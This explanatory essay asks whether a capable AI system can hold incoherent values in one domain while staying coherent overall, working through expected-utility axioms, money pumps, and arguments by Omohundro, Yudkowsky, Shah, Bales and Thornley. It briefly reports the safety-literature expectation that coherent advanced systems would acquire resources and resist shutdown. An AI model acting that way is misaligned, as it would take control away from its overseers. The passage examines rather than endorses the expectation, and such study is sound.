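# Can an AI system be capable overall and still lack coherent values in one domain?

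## What does it mean to be coherent in one domain and not in another?

In decision theory, an agent's choices are coherent when one set of goals could account for all of them. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Someone who always takes the cheaper of two equally good flights is coherent, at least about flights. If someone pays extra for a morning flight on Monday and pays extra to avoid one on Tuesday, with nothing different between the two days, their choices are incoherent because no one set of goals explains both.

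A person can be coherent in one domain and not in another. An accountant, for example, can keep faultless books and contradict himself every week about what he wants to eat. AI safety researchers have argued about coherence since the late 2000s, but most of that discussion treats it as something a whole agent either has or lacks. Much of their interest is in what coherence would let an outsider predict about a system. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* recounts that writers on the subject often expect coherent, advanced systems to look goal-directed, acquire resources and resist being shut down. Whether a highly capable AI system could be like the accountant is a harder question, and answering it requires defining several terms first, partly because researchers use the word "coherence" for at least four different things.

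### Preferences and the four axioms

A preference here is a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available. For example, a traveller who takes the train whenever both the train and the bus are running prefers the train. This definition doesn't depend on feelings, so it applies to software as well as to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be something more, a judgement that one option is better, which they use to explain the choice.

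The standard theory places four conditions, or axioms, on preferences.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An investor comparing two portfolios can usually meet this requirement. It is much less clear that anyone can meet it when comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a buyer choosing among three cars prefers B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety, and A to C for its looks. Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Some philosophers accept such cycles. Others, including John Broome, reply that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

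Continuity requires that if the agent ranks A below B and B below C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain. It follows that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a gain if its chance is small enough. Many people deny this when the bad outcome is their own death and the gain is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

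Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, because the chance of getting water is the same in both.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent chooses the option with the higher number. Under uncertainty the agent chooses the higher expected number, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

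EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Here L is a lottery that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Utilities can be derived from choices between lotteries. For example, if a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, we can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, and the traveller's choices stay the same.

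John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, a single broken axiom is enough to rule out any such utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break independence. In the Encyclopedia's version there are a hundred numbered tickets. First choice: a sure $2,400, or else a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. Many people take the sure money, which implies

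0.34·u($2,400) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500),

once the 66 tickets that pay the same on both sides have cancelled out. In the second choice those 66 tickets pay nothing on either side, so the options are $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many people now go for the $2,500, and that implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No numbers satisfy both. A good many of those who choose this way see nothing wrong with it even so, and incoherence in the technical sense is therefore not automatically a mistake.

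The theorem describes only agents that satisfy the axioms. It does not imply that capable agents must satisfy them, and, as *there are no coherence theorems* stresses, it does not refer to exploitation or loss. Concluding that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility requires further premises about what happens to agents that break the axioms.

Whether an agent is coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. His example is an agent twitching on the ground, which maximises utility if its utility function ranks that exact sequence of twitches highest. For coherence to be a useful test,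 some behaviour has to fail it, so "coherent" has to mean describable by one utility function over outcomes of a kind stated in advance, such as amounts of fruit and money, and not whole life histories.

### A money pump, with prices

The usual argument that violating an axiom harms an agent is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it started with. In an example from AI Impacts, an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay ten cents to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple and a dollar, it will trade the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves it with an apple and 70 cents.

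| Trade | Holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Apple and $1.00 |
| Apple for quince, 10 cents | Quince and $0.90 |
| Quince for pear, 10 cents | Pear and $0.80 |
| Pear for apple, 10 cents | Apple and $0.70 |

After three swaps at ten cents each, the agent has its apple back and is thirty cents poorer. Two more rounds leave it with an apple and ten cents, and one more swap leaves it with a quince and no money. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to assign a higher number to the apple than to the pear, to the pear than to the quince, and to the quince than to the apple.

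Accepting the trades is a dominated strategy, meaning it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The agent could have refused every swap and kept the apple and the dollar. It loses only if somebody offers the whole circuit of trades and it accepts each one without looking ahead to the next.

### Two ways for domains to go wrong

A domain is a stated class of options or situations, such as medical spending, religious questions or coding tasks. Whether an agent looks coherent in a domain depends partly on where someone draws the boundary. Preferences between only two options cannot form a cycle, so any agent will look coherent in every domain if the domains are small enough.

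Suppose a program makes purchases for a large employer. Its overseers offer it pairs of items at equal prices and record what it buys.

| Domain | Offer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | Scanner or extra nurse | Scanner |
| Medical spending | Extra nurse or vaccines | Extra nurse |
| Medical spending | Vaccines or scanner | Vaccines |
| Office equipment | Laptop or printer | Laptop |
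| Office equipment | Printer or desk | Printer |
| Office equipment | Laptop or desk | Laptop |

The office purchases fit a utility function (for example, laptop 3, printer 2, desk 1), but the medical purchases form a cycle, as in the fruit example. This is within-domain incoherence, meaning that no single utility function fits the choices inside one domain. The program is still coherent about office equipment, so its office records would not reveal the problem.

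A second program deals with medical spending and workplace safety. In each, it can pay to prevent one day of illness among the staff. It receives each offer separately and starts with the same budget each time.

| Domain | Price of preventing one day of illness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | $200 | Accepts |
| Medical spending | $300 | Declines |
| Workplace safety | $40 | Accepts |
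| Workplace safety | $60 | Declines |

The program's choices are coherent within each domain. In medical spending it acts as if preventing a day of illness is worth between $200 and $300, and in workplace safety as if it is worth between $40 and $60. No single figure fits both. This is between-domain incoherence, where the choices in each domain fit a utility function but no single utility function fits the choices in both. It can also lead to dominated strategies. If the program gets the $200 medical offer and the $60 safety offer on the same morning, it accepts the first and declines the second. Doing the reverse would have prevented the same one day of illness for $140 less.

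That verdict assumes that a day of illness is the same outcome whichever budget prevents it. If the employer actually cares more about days that doctors prevent, there are two kinds of outcome, and a single utility function can assign them different values without incoherence. This is why the outcomes must be stated in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the program could explain away any clash by splitting one outcome into two.

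An agent may also rank options within each domain but not across domains. For example, a charity's grant-making program might rank all reading schemes against one another and all health schemes against one another, but have no ranking of reading against health. When it must choose between the two, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. From outside this looks like indifference, but slightly improving one option can distinguish them. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will switch to whichever pot gains an extra dollar. In an example from *there are no coherence theorems*, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may well still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that responds this way has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

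The theorem implies that no single utility function represents such an agent, but its choices need not contain a cycle or two conflicting prices. Whether such gaps in its preferences count as incoherence is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, and that most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in the gaps without violating the other requirements. The grant-making program could meet this weaker requirement by settling on a rate of exchange between reading and health. The program with two prices for a day of illness could not, because adding preferences would not remove the conflict between choices it already makes.

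Some writers think that minds normally have gaps, or something like them. The essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* presents values as context-dependent influences on decisions. On this view, someone who likes both dogs and diamonds can learn to plan without wasting resources that would bring more of either, and still not apply one utility function in all contexts.

### Other things that go by the name of coherence

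So far, coherence has meant a relation among preferences. Researchers also use the word, or a similar one, for three properties that have little to do with whether a utility function exists.

Consistency can mean giving the same answer on repeated attempts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, sent an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, through grids with walls and a goal square, ten times per grid. Its moves from a given square varied between runs, and they varied more on bigger grids and on grids with more walls. (A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from such variation rather than from a consistent mistake.) Variation by itself isn't a sign of contradictory values, since even the ideal agent the researchers used for comparison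 picks at random between two equally short routes to the goal. Repeatability doesn't show that values are coherent either. The fruit trader would still be a money pump if it chose the quince over the apple a thousand times out of a thousand and made its other two choices just as reliably.

Coherence can also mean keeping to one plan through a long task. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) uses "long-term coherence" for the ability to carry out tasks over long periods, and tests it by having language models run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but the performance of early-2025 models often deteriorated over long runs. Later benchmarks have made the task longer and the business bigger; *AutoVend* (2026) lists a successor that covers a simulated year, along with others built around supermarkets and online stores. Such businesses test persistence because a decision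 about stock affects the cash balance long afterwards. These benchmarks mainly score the money at the end, and an agent with fully coherent preferences can still lose money by forgetting a delivery.

People also call an agent coherent when all its activities serve one purpose. AI Impacts describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views on everything, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its central business the next. The company wastes effort even if the executives aren't scheming against one another.

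Each of these properties can exist without the others. A recorded telephone menu gives the same answer every time, but it has no plan that outlasts the call, and its branches can work against each other, as when one signs customers up and another lets them cancel. A builder for hire may follow one design through two years of work, but he might have drawn a different house if the same client had come on another day, and his next job may be to demolish this one. A volunteer can devote all their time to one cause but start a new campaign every week, abandon it within days, and give a different answer each time someone asks what to do next.

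Preferences can be coherent without serving a common purpose. For example, a single utility function can value chess, gardening and paying off a cousin's debts, and trade them off at consistent rates.

### Capability and goal-directed behaviour

Capability means how reliably a system completes a wide range of assigned tasks. This definition is based on results, so it leaves open whether the system has goals of its own and how it would prioritize tasks if it had to choose between them.

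Goal-directed behaviour is, in the words of Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". An agent can fit that description and be bad at it. To measure the difference, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as a ratio:

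goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

In one of their tasks, an agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can learn a block's height only by taking noisy measurements, but it can take as many as it likes. Suppose, using invented figures, that random towers average 15 cm, that a model could reach 16.8 cm if it used its measuring skill in full, and that its towers actually average 15.9 cm. It has achieved 0.9 cm of a possible 1.8 cm improvement, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. The researchers estimate a figure like the 16.8 cm by testing each skill alone and simulating what the agent would achieve if it applied all of them in full. A model that measures badly but makes full use of the skill it has scores 1, even though its towers are mediocre.

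The opposite combination, having a skill but not fully using it, was common among the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025. Most were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Those models are now old and the tasks were small, so the result is better evidence that a model's skill and its use of that skill can differ than of how much they differ in current systems.

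Inferring goals from success or failure is risky for the same reason. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. Success can also mislead. In one of their grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. This behaviour is almost invisible in the success rate, which also can't show whether the agent had a stray preference for keys or only a habit left over from other puzzles.

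## Why would a capable agent have to be coherent in every domain?

A system can complete its tasks reliably without having settled how much each task matters. Some writers on AI safety doubt that this can last. They argue that a system with contradictory priorities wastes resources, that a sufficiently capable system will notice the waste, and that it can stop the waste only by becoming coherent in everything it does.

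### The argument as a list of premises

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. He explained why in a short lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose the designers of a chess-playing robot also want it to play checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to choose between the games, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. An agent that doesn't act as if it had a utility function is, in Omohundro's terms, open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and gain nothing in return by its own standards. For example, someone whose preferences among three cities form a cycle will keep driving from one to the next, wasting time and energy even if nobody is trying to cheat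 them.

Business rivals and natural selection tend to remove such flaws only when competitors are exploiting them. Omohundro expected that a machine that can examine and rewrite itself would consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including those nobody has found yet.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if an agent never follows a dominated strategy, we can describe its behaviour with a utility function. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherence theorems* describes the requirement as a "consistent global preference ordering". An agent would not meet this requirement if its preference ordering for medical spending conflicted with its ordering for office equipment.

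Omohundro and Yudkowsky don't number their premises. A version that draws on both, and makes the role of domains explicit, runs as follows:

1. The agent cares about outcomes of a kind stated in advance, such as lives saved or money left over, and wants more of them.
2. If no single utility function over those outcomes fits all the agent's choices, then in some situations it follows a dominated strategy.
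3. The agent's domains draw on a shared resource, so a conflict between two domains can cost it something, just as a contradiction inside one domain can.
4. A sufficiently capable agent finds and removes its dominated strategies, including those that nobody has exploited yet.
5. Therefore, the choices of a sufficiently capable agent fit one utility function, within every domain and across all of them.

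The money pump supports premise 2 for agents whose preferences form a cycle. Yudkowsky makes a similar case for agents that break the independence axiom, using a variant of the Allais choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that ends the game with nothing half the time. Suppose a switch selects between the two options and starts on the $1 million option. Before the toss, someone with these preferences will pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the game continues, they will pay another penny to move it back. They have then lost two cents and the switch is where it began, although someone who foresaw the second payment would not have made the first.

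Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem exists, not proofs. For the mathematics, he refers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* directly disputes Premise 2, arguing that agents with incomplete preferences can also avoid dominated strategies.

### A hospital with one budget

Yudkowsky's main example comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. Most were angry with the administrator for even considering the question. They treated the boy's life as belonging to a domain where money should not be a consideration.

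But the other spending may save lives as well. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, three of which are in this table.

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | About $33,000 |
| Liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

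Suppose Robert cares nothing for money, counts every life equally and wants to save as many as he can. Then his spending will look as if he had put a price on a life. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. If no price fits his decisions, he must have rejected an option that was cheaper per life than one he accepted, and he could have saved more people with the same money.

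Robert doesn't need to have such a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. The price is an opportunity cost, because each dollar he spends on one patient could have helped another.

The single price is reliable only for options that are small compared with the budget. Saving 100,000 lives for $200 million would cost only $2,000 per life, but Robert doesn't have $200 million. If he has $4 million left, he may have to pass up an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million and take one that saves 8 lives for $4 million.

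Robert might think one child's life is worth the lives of five grandparents. In that case he could reasonably move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, even though this would save fewer lives in total. But he would still lose by using contradictory exchange rates. Yudkowsky shows why with an example about fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. This is a loss however much she likes oranges, as long as she values apples.

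### Two departments

Robert chooses from a single list, but most large organisations divide the list among departments. Suppose one department of a health ministry spends $2 million for each additional life it saves, and another spends $200,000. Moving $2 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save ten.

If each department sticks to its own price, the incoherence is between domains, like that of the program with two prices for a day of illness. An auditor who looked at either department alone would find nothing wrong. The nine lives are lost because the two prices differ, so only someone who compares both sets of accounts can discover the loss.

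Let A(x) be the number of lives the first department saves with x dollars, B(y) the number the second saves with y dollars, and M the total budget. The ministry wants to maximise

A(x) + B(M − x).

If each extra dollar in a department saves a little less than the one before, and both departments should get some money, the best division is the one at which

A′(x) = B′(M − x),

where A′ and B′ are the lives saved per extra dollar. At present A′ is 1/2,000,000 and B′ is 1/200,000. As money moves, the first department cuts its least effective projects and the second starts on less effective ones, so the two figures approach each other. They might meet at $600,000 per life, and from then on no transfer would help.

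The argument assumes that a life counts the same in both departments. If the ministry gives lives in the first department a weight of v and lives in the second a weight of w, the condition becomes v·A′(x) = w·B′(M − x). If v is ten times w, the present division is already the best one. Someone who chose the weights afterwards could justify almost any division this way, which is why premise 1 fixes the outcomes beforehand. More evidence could also rule out such a justification. For example, if the ministry's ambulance service serves both groups of patients and treats their lives as equal, no single pair of weights fits both the budget and the ambulance service.

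The ministry loses lives only because it could move money between departments. If a donor's legacy funds the first department and the law forbids spending it elsewhere, the ministry can't make the transfer, so its strategy isn't dominated. The same applies to a program that ranks chess openings and recommends hymns, if neither job uses up anything the other needs. But a cycle inside one domain can make the agent lose money or time without involving a second domain.

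Premise 3 is therefore a matter of degree. Almost everything one computer does draws on the same processing time, but when there is plenty to spare, using it badly in one domain takes little away from another. A conflict between domains causes large losses when the shared resource is scarce and easy to move between them.

### Life-saving programmes in the United States

The ministry has real counterparts. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

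The following year, in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures on which the country was spending about $21 billion a year. They estimated that this money prevented about 57,000 deaths annually, and that spending the same amount on the most cost-effective of the measures would have prevented about 60,000 more.

Some of the spread has other explanations. The medians are for the measures analysts had studied, which may differ from what each agency bought with its last dollar. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later objected that many of the costliest environmental measures in the data had never taken effect. The public may also care more about risks a factory imposes on its neighbours than about risks people choose, but it would have to care almost 150 times as much to account for the gap between the medical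 and toxic-substance medians.

Premise 3 is also open to question, because much of the cost of controlling toxic substances falls on private companies. The government can't spend a chemical firm's savings on vaccines unless it first collects them in tax. To the extent that the money was never in a shared budget, no single official could have prevented those 60,000 deaths by reallocating it.

Despite these reservations, the studies are good evidence that organisations can do difficult work well in each of several domains and still be badly incoherent between them. They are weaker evidence against premise 4, because a government is a collection of agencies with their own laws and budgets. Omohundro remarked that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between "two or more local rationalities", but he expected a self-improving machine to find and resolve these conflicts. A single AI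 system in charge of the whole $21 billion could move money more easily than Congress can.

### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, proves a result about such losses that doesn't involve prices, trades or opponents. The theorem applies to a world that is always in one of several states. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. Specialists call this a deterministic Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state at each time. The agent values only the final state for its own sake.

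Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value. They also show that these are the policies whose contradictory choices, taken together, connect every final state to every other.

Imagine a robot in a house with a library, a kitchen and a garage. It can move from any room to any other in one step, but it always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, the library must be worth at least as much as the kitchen, because a robot in the library could move to the kitchen and doesn't. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of rooms, in both directions, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same.

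The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in state s at time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that it can reach from s in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest reachable value. Suppose an agent can move to X or Y from either of two states, and it moves to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice requires X to be worth at least as much as Y, and the second requires the reverse, so X and Y must have equal value. The final state the agent reaches through X must then be worth the same as the one it reaches through Y. Other pairs of conflicting choices produce more equalities. If these link every final state, all final states have the same value.

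The theorem rules out less than the coherence argument needs. Suppose the house also has a boiler room, which the robot always leaves for the library. If we give the boiler room a value of 0 and each of the other three rooms a value of 1, the robot's policy is optimal. Its contradictory choices among the three rooms count as indifference, and its choices about the boiler room are coherent. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's test while making coherent choices about some outcomes and contradictory choices about others.

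To distinguish a contradiction from indifference, we need to see the agent's choices leave it worse off. Suppose the final state includes the robot's bank balance, and the robot pays a dollar to go from the library to the kitchen and another dollar to go back. It ends up in the library with two dollars less than if it had stayed. This is a loss if the robot wants money, but the same policy may be optimal if it wants to be poor. Whether we can call the robot incoherent therefore depends again on premise 1.

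Wentworth and Lorell add that their result extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If an agent comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, it can make contradictory choices between two options only when their values differ by no more than about ε. An agent that achieves 99% of the achievable value has lost only 1% to all its mistakes, including incoherence. But it might lose that whole 1% in one minor domain where nearly all its choices are bad. High overall performance therefore limits the total value lost to incoherence, and the limit is strictest in the domains where most of the value lies.

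The setting leaves out uncertainty, which is why the title includes the word "toy". Wentworth and Lorell note that their proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in, as is true of nearly every real agent.

### Does every agent maximise something?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah objects to the coherence argument by pointing out that even a twitching agent maximises a utility function that ranks its exact sequence of twitches highest. A similar function exists for any agent. It assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which the agent does what it would in fact do at each step, and 0 to every other history. The agent is then certain to get 1, the highest utility available.

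Shah's objection removes premise 1. If the agent may care about anything, including the exact order of its own movements, then any possible set of choices fits some utility function. Even the fruit trader maximises one, on which going round the circle is better than keeping the thirty cents. Premise 2 therefore never applies, and the conclusion is true of any system, capable or not.

The usual reply is to restore premise 1. According to Wentworth and Lorell, coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over specific things, rather than over anything at all. They give value only to the final state, because if they could also reward earlier steps, they could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it did. Yudkowsky similarly stipulates that Robert cares only about lives. If outcomes are limited to fruit and money, the fruit trader fails the test for coherence, and so do many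 other possible agents.

This reply makes the argument work for agents that care about future states or resources, but Shah had already questioned whether AI systems must be like that. He agrees that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has more interesting consequences when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. But he points out that these snapshots leave out things people care about, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be limited to snapshots. For example, two hospitals might end the year with the same number of living patients and the same bank balance, though one of them deceived its patients. People who object to the deception care about how the hospital reached that result, which the snapshot doesn't show.

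A system could care about results in one domain and about conduct in another. For example, when planning deliveries it might care only about what arrives and when, but still refuse to mislead customers however many sales it loses. A test that counts only sales would make that refusal look wasteful, although it need not involve any contradiction. The tester could fix this by adding "customers misled" to the list of outcomes. But each addition makes it easier for some utility function to fit the system's choices, and a long enough list brings back Shah's problem that one can be found to fit any behaviour. Premise 1 therefore has to be established separately for each system and domain, and decision theory can't do that by itself. Grace replies to Shah differently, saying that agents face pressure to be coherent but that logic doesn't guarantee they will be.

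### Which losses are worth removing?

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concentrates on premise 4. He argues that an agent can avoid the exploitation it actually faces without satisfying the axioms everywhere. Suppose an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral. To profit from them, someone would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them and possess the mineral. If nobody is in that position, the system gains nothing by removing the cycle.

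Even an agent that satisfies the axioms perfectly is still vulnerable to the most common kinds of exploitation. People usually take advantage of others by lying, making threats, or knowing more about the stock market than the person they are dealing with. They rarely do it by offering a circuit of trades that leaves the other person with the same goods and less money. An agent's designers might therefore protect it better by teaching it about finance than by checking its preferences for cycles.

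Checking preferences for coherence also takes effort. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, calculating expected utility for all its options takes more computation than any machine could perform. Approximations are feasible but still take effort. An agent may also have reasons not to correct incoherent preferences. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that is designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it might give the successor a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which its designer regards as paying for something worse.

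Some successful organisations also seem to tolerate incoherent preferences. Suppose three directors on a company board rank three plans, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each director's ranking is coherent, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards in fiercely competitive industries still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the resulting cycles do little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, likewise distinguishes being exploitable from being driven to change. It argues that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will become an expected utility maximiser, and that real agents can only be approximately rational.

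Bales also finds a gap in premise 2, since nobody has produced a money pump against agents that break the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance, and so on without limit. This may be foolish, but each penny reduces the risk, so the agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss.

Bales's point about hypothetical opponents does little to weaken premise 4 in the example of the two departments. That example doesn't need an opponent, because the ministry loses lives every time it divides its budget, whether or not anyone outside knows how it makes its decisions. Wentworth and Lorell's robot has no opponent either.

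His point about costs applies to both kinds of incoherence. The ministry pays $2 million for a life that it could have saved for $200,000, wasting $1.8 million each time. If an audit that would reveal the problem costs $50,000, a capable ministry will pay for it. But if the two departments share only a $1,000 training fund, the most they can waste through the same conflict is $900, and the ministry does better to leave it alone. Omohundro allowed for this in his lecture, where he expected a machine to have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". With that condition included, premise 4 leads to coherence only in domains where incoherence wastes more resources than finding and fixing it would take.

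Bales considers the weaker conclusion that an advanced system might behave as if it maximised expected utility only in the situations it meets most often, or in those where others are most likely to exploit it. Such a system would be most coherent about matters that come up often and involve scarce resources. Its contradictions could last indefinitely in rare or trivial matters, and between domains that share very little.

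Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to calculate. But he argues that if a powerful machine contradicts itself because avoiding the contradictions is too hard even for it, humans won't be able to see them either, so they should expect the machine to look coherent. This argument holds only in domains where the machine is better than its observers at spotting contradictions. A system that is superhuman at logistics but mediocre at marking essays could still contradict itself about essays in ways that any teacher would notice.

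## Can an agent leave two domains uncompared without losing by it?

The health ministry's two departments lose lives because they put different prices on a life. The charity's grant-making program has no exchange rate between its two domains, reading and health. Premise 2 of the coherence argument implies that an agent with incomplete preferences like these will follow a dominated strategy in some situations. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), and people were still arguing about it in 2026.

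### The missing theorem

Thornley defines a coherence theorem as a theorem that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety cite several results as coherence theorems. He examines each and concludes that none fits this definition.

Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the related later theorems of Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey are not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The grant-making program could have faultless probabilities for how many patients a clinic will treat and still have no view on whether the clinic is better than a reading scheme.

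Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, comes closest. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of n situations it is in. We can describe each policy by the utilities it would yield in those situations, (u₁, …, uₙ). If no available policy does at least as well in every situation and better in one, then, provided the agent may also randomise, there are weights p₁ to pₙ for which its policy achieves the highest available value of

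p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Once we scale the weights to add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities, so the policy maximises expected utility. Thornley objects that the theorem starts from lists of utilities, which an agent has only if its preferences are already complete and transitive. Single numbers assigned to clinics and reading schemes can't represent the program's preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. He finds a similar mistake in a 2007 paper, where Omohundro assumes that preferences without cycles put all options in one order.

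A lot therefore depends on completeness. An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, as the examples of the wedding album and the Fabergé egg showed. Doubts about the axiom long predate the debate about AI. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without it in 1962. More recently, *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on how descriptions influence choices, calls it "normatively dubious".

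### A swap that goes wrong

Even if no theorem establishes completeness, a money-pump argument might. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each of the four axioms, including continuity, for which Bales saw none. The arguments for the axioms other than completeness assume completeness, so they depend on the argument for it. That argument uses a pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

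Suppose the grant-making program has approved a clinic that will treat 1,000 patients a year. The charity offers to replace it with a reading scheme for 300 children. If the program accepts, the charity will offer to replace the reading scheme with a smaller clinic that treats 900 patients a year. The program knows about both offers from the start. It prefers the larger clinic to the smaller one, and it has no preference between the reading scheme and either clinic.

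The agent may accept the first offer, because it doesn't prefer the larger clinic to the reading scheme, and the second, because it doesn't prefer the reading scheme to the smaller clinic. If it accepts both, it has followed a dominated strategy, because it ends up with a worse clinic than the one it could have kept by refusing.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley points out that the coherence argument has to show something different, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will in fact have complete preferences. This money pump is also weaker than the one that ruined the fruit trader. The trader's preferences led it to accept each trade in the cycle, but the grant-making program could refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences.

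### A rule that blocks the pump

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The table compares this policy with tossing a fair coin whenever the program has no preference.

| What the program does | What it ends up with | Chance with coin tosses alone | Chance with coin tosses and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
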